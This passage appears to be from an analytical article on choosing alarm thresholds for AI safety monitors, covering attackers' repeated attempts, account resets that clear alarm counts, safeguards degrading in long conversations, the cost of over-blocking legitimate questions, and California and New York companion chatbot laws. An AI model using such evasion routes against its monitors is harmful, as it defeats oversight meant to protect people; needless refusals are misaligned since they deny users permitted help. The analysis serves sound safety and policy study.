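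Thresholds can also vary by user. OpenAI's new limits on practical weapons information for teenagers apply even when a question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*), which amounts to a very low threshold for that group. This is easier to defend for a 14-year-old than for an adult hunter, who loses more when a chatbot won't discuss firearms. But Rijo reports that the limits apply to users OpenAI believes are under 18, so an adult hunter the company mistakes for a minor will face them too.

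### The case for low thresholds

The threshold depends on the base rate multiplied by the cost of a miss, so rarity can offset severity. A danger that is 1,000 times worse than another but also 1,000 times rarer leads to almost the same threshold. The usual argument for low thresholds is that the worst harms are enormous, which is also why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin. A biological attack could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken block delays a biologist by a few minutes.

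Nobody knows either number well for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Estimating the cost of missing a request for help with a pathogen means guessing how many people who ask are serious, how many of those could finish the work, how much the answer would help, and how many people would die. If these guesses together leave the cost ratio uncertain by a factor of 1,000, say between 10 and 10,000, the best false alarm rate for the example monitor could be anywhere from 0.12% to 23%. People at opposite ends of that range can't use the formula to settle their disagreement. The formula also puts no upper limit on M, and a large enough M justifies blocking everything, which would make releasing the model pointless.

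A better classifier makes the disagreement less important, so companies that dispute the cost of a catastrophe can still agree on spending money to improve the classifier. With d′ = 6, the best false alarm rate ranges from 0.008% to 0.4% across the same thousandfold uncertainty, and the hit rate stays above 98%.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the monitor catches 75% of dangerous requests and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 94%. Lowering the threshold until the monitor catches 93% reduces that chance to about 50%, but raises the false alarm rate to 6.7%. This delays a persistent attacker but doesn't stop them.

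Counting alarms can work better. Suppose the monitor keeps its 1% false alarm rate and the company suspends an account only after three alarms. An attacker who needs ten answers would almost never get them all before the third alarm. If errors were independent, only 1.4% of harmless 50-turn conversations would reach three alarms, although most of the crime novelist's would. But an attacker who needs a single answer would get it before the third alarm 58% of the time, and opening a new account resets the count. Repeated attempts are therefore a stronger reason for a low threshold when one answer is enough to do serious damage than when the attacker needs many.

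In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its blocking classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe content was, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

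A chatbot's own training can prevent harm when the monitor misses a danger, so a miss matters more if that training becomes less reliable during a conversation. Suppose the chatbot responds safely to 95% of the dangers its monitor misses early in a conversation, but only 80% later on. A miss then leads to harm four times as often. If the best threshold was 2.27 at the start, it falls to 1.81, which triples the false alarm rate from 1.2% to 3.6%. This supports more caution late in a conversation, although false alarms also do more harm then, because the user has already had several and has more work to lose.

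OpenAI has reported progress since that admission, which is more than a year old. The updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

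OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary answers written with and without its notes on earlier warning signs. This result is an average, so a small group of users could still get many false alarms. Still, it suggests that fixing the chatbot can reduce misses in long conversations while burdening harmless users less than a stricter monitor would.

### The case for higher thresholds

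Critics of low thresholds argue that people ignore alerts that are nearly always wrong. This argument is persuasive when the alerts go to parents or overworked reviewers, but it doesn't apply when they trigger automatic blocks or second checks.

They also argue that false alarms push users towards less protected systems. This could do serious harm to people in distress if they move to a companion app with no crisis protocol, but none if they move to another chatbot that responds just as well. Nobody has measured how many people make each move. The argument reverses for attackers, because the monitor is meant to limit the help they get, and an attacker who gives up on a strong model and settles for a weaker one gets less.

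Lost help may be the most neglected harm from false alarms. Some blocked questions are about overdoses, poisons or symptoms, and a good answer could prevent the same kind of harm the monitor is meant to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 false alarms on questions about poisons leads to a death because a frightened parent didn't get an answer, and that one in 100 misses leads to a death. If only deaths count, a miss is then at most ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and the best false alarm rate for the example monitor is 0.12%. Anyone who defends a ratio of 1,000 for such questions is assuming that blocked answers almost never affect anyone's safety. Showing a helpline banner beside a full answer avoids most of this harm.

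Users may also censor themselves if they know OpenAI may report them to the authorities. 虎嗅网 compares this to the dilemma in the American Tarasoff case, which concerned therapists' duty to warn people their patients threaten. A patient who expects to be reported may say nothing, and then nobody can help the patient or protect the intended victim. Self-censorship would also lower d′, the monitor's ability to distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones, so a lower threshold would catch fewer cases than the company expects. Such self-censorship is plausible, but no study has measured how often it happens with chatbots.

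Geist (2026), writing about Canada after Tumbler Ridge, opposes lowering the standard for reporting users to the police. He wants companies to disclose their escalation standards and the annual totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If those standards prove too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones that balance safety and privacy. Starting with disclosure seems sensible, because the public can't judge whether a threshold is too high without knowing what it is. Annual totals alone won't show whether it is too high, though, because they don't separate correct referrals from mistaken ones.

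A low threshold is easiest to justify when the alarm triggers a minor action, and a high one when it brings in other people. Setting a separate threshold for each action resolves much of the dispute. The hardest remaining cases are automatic blocks on subjects such as biology, where a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm can deprive a legitimate researcher of the tool.

### What the law requires

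California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and sustain a relationship with the user. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025, SB 243) bars a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the company must publish the protocol's details online. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, and certain bots in video games.

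New York's approach is similar. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when it detects either. The law doesn't define what counts as an expression of self-harm or which efforts are reasonable, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. Neither state sets a hit rate, a false alarm rate or a threshold.

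Both laws refer to what the user expresses, and it is unclear whether that includes the suicide note the novelist writes for a character. A cautious company will show the notice anyway.

Both states also require repeated reminders, which run on a clock and not on any sign of danger:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | When the system detects such an expression |
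| Regular reminders | At least every three hours, for users the company knows are minors | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and at least every three hours after that, for all users |
| Content of the reminder | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | The user is not talking to a human |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people who suffer an injury | Action by the attorney general |

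The New York reminder rules appear in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. A user who talks for nine hours could see three or four reminders on a day when nothing is wrong. These reminders don't count as false alarms, but if they look like crisis notices, users could learn to overlook both. Neither law specifies whether a second mention of suicide in the same conversation needs a second referral, so companies have to decide how long a banner can stay hidden after it first appears.

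The laws can penalize a company that lacks a protocol or whose protocol fails to refer someone in crisis, but not one that shows needless notices, even to a million users. In California, a person injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. New York allows civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day but no private lawsuits, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The laws therefore increase M for the company and leave F unchanged, which lowers its threshold.

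This incentive matters little for helpline notices, because a false alarm does little harm and a low threshold is probably right anyway. It would be more worrying if a law created the same incentive for notices to parents or calls to the police. US federal law allows companies to disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard, according to 虎嗅网.

From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish the figures. They don't have to report how many referrals were mistaken, how many people in crisis received no referral, or how many conversations took place. In a million conversations, 1,000 of them dangerous, the example monitor would issue about 11,000 referrals with a threshold of 2.33 and 68,000 with a threshold of 1.50. Readers could wrongly conclude from the larger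 number that a company had more troubled users or was more careful, when only the threshold differed.
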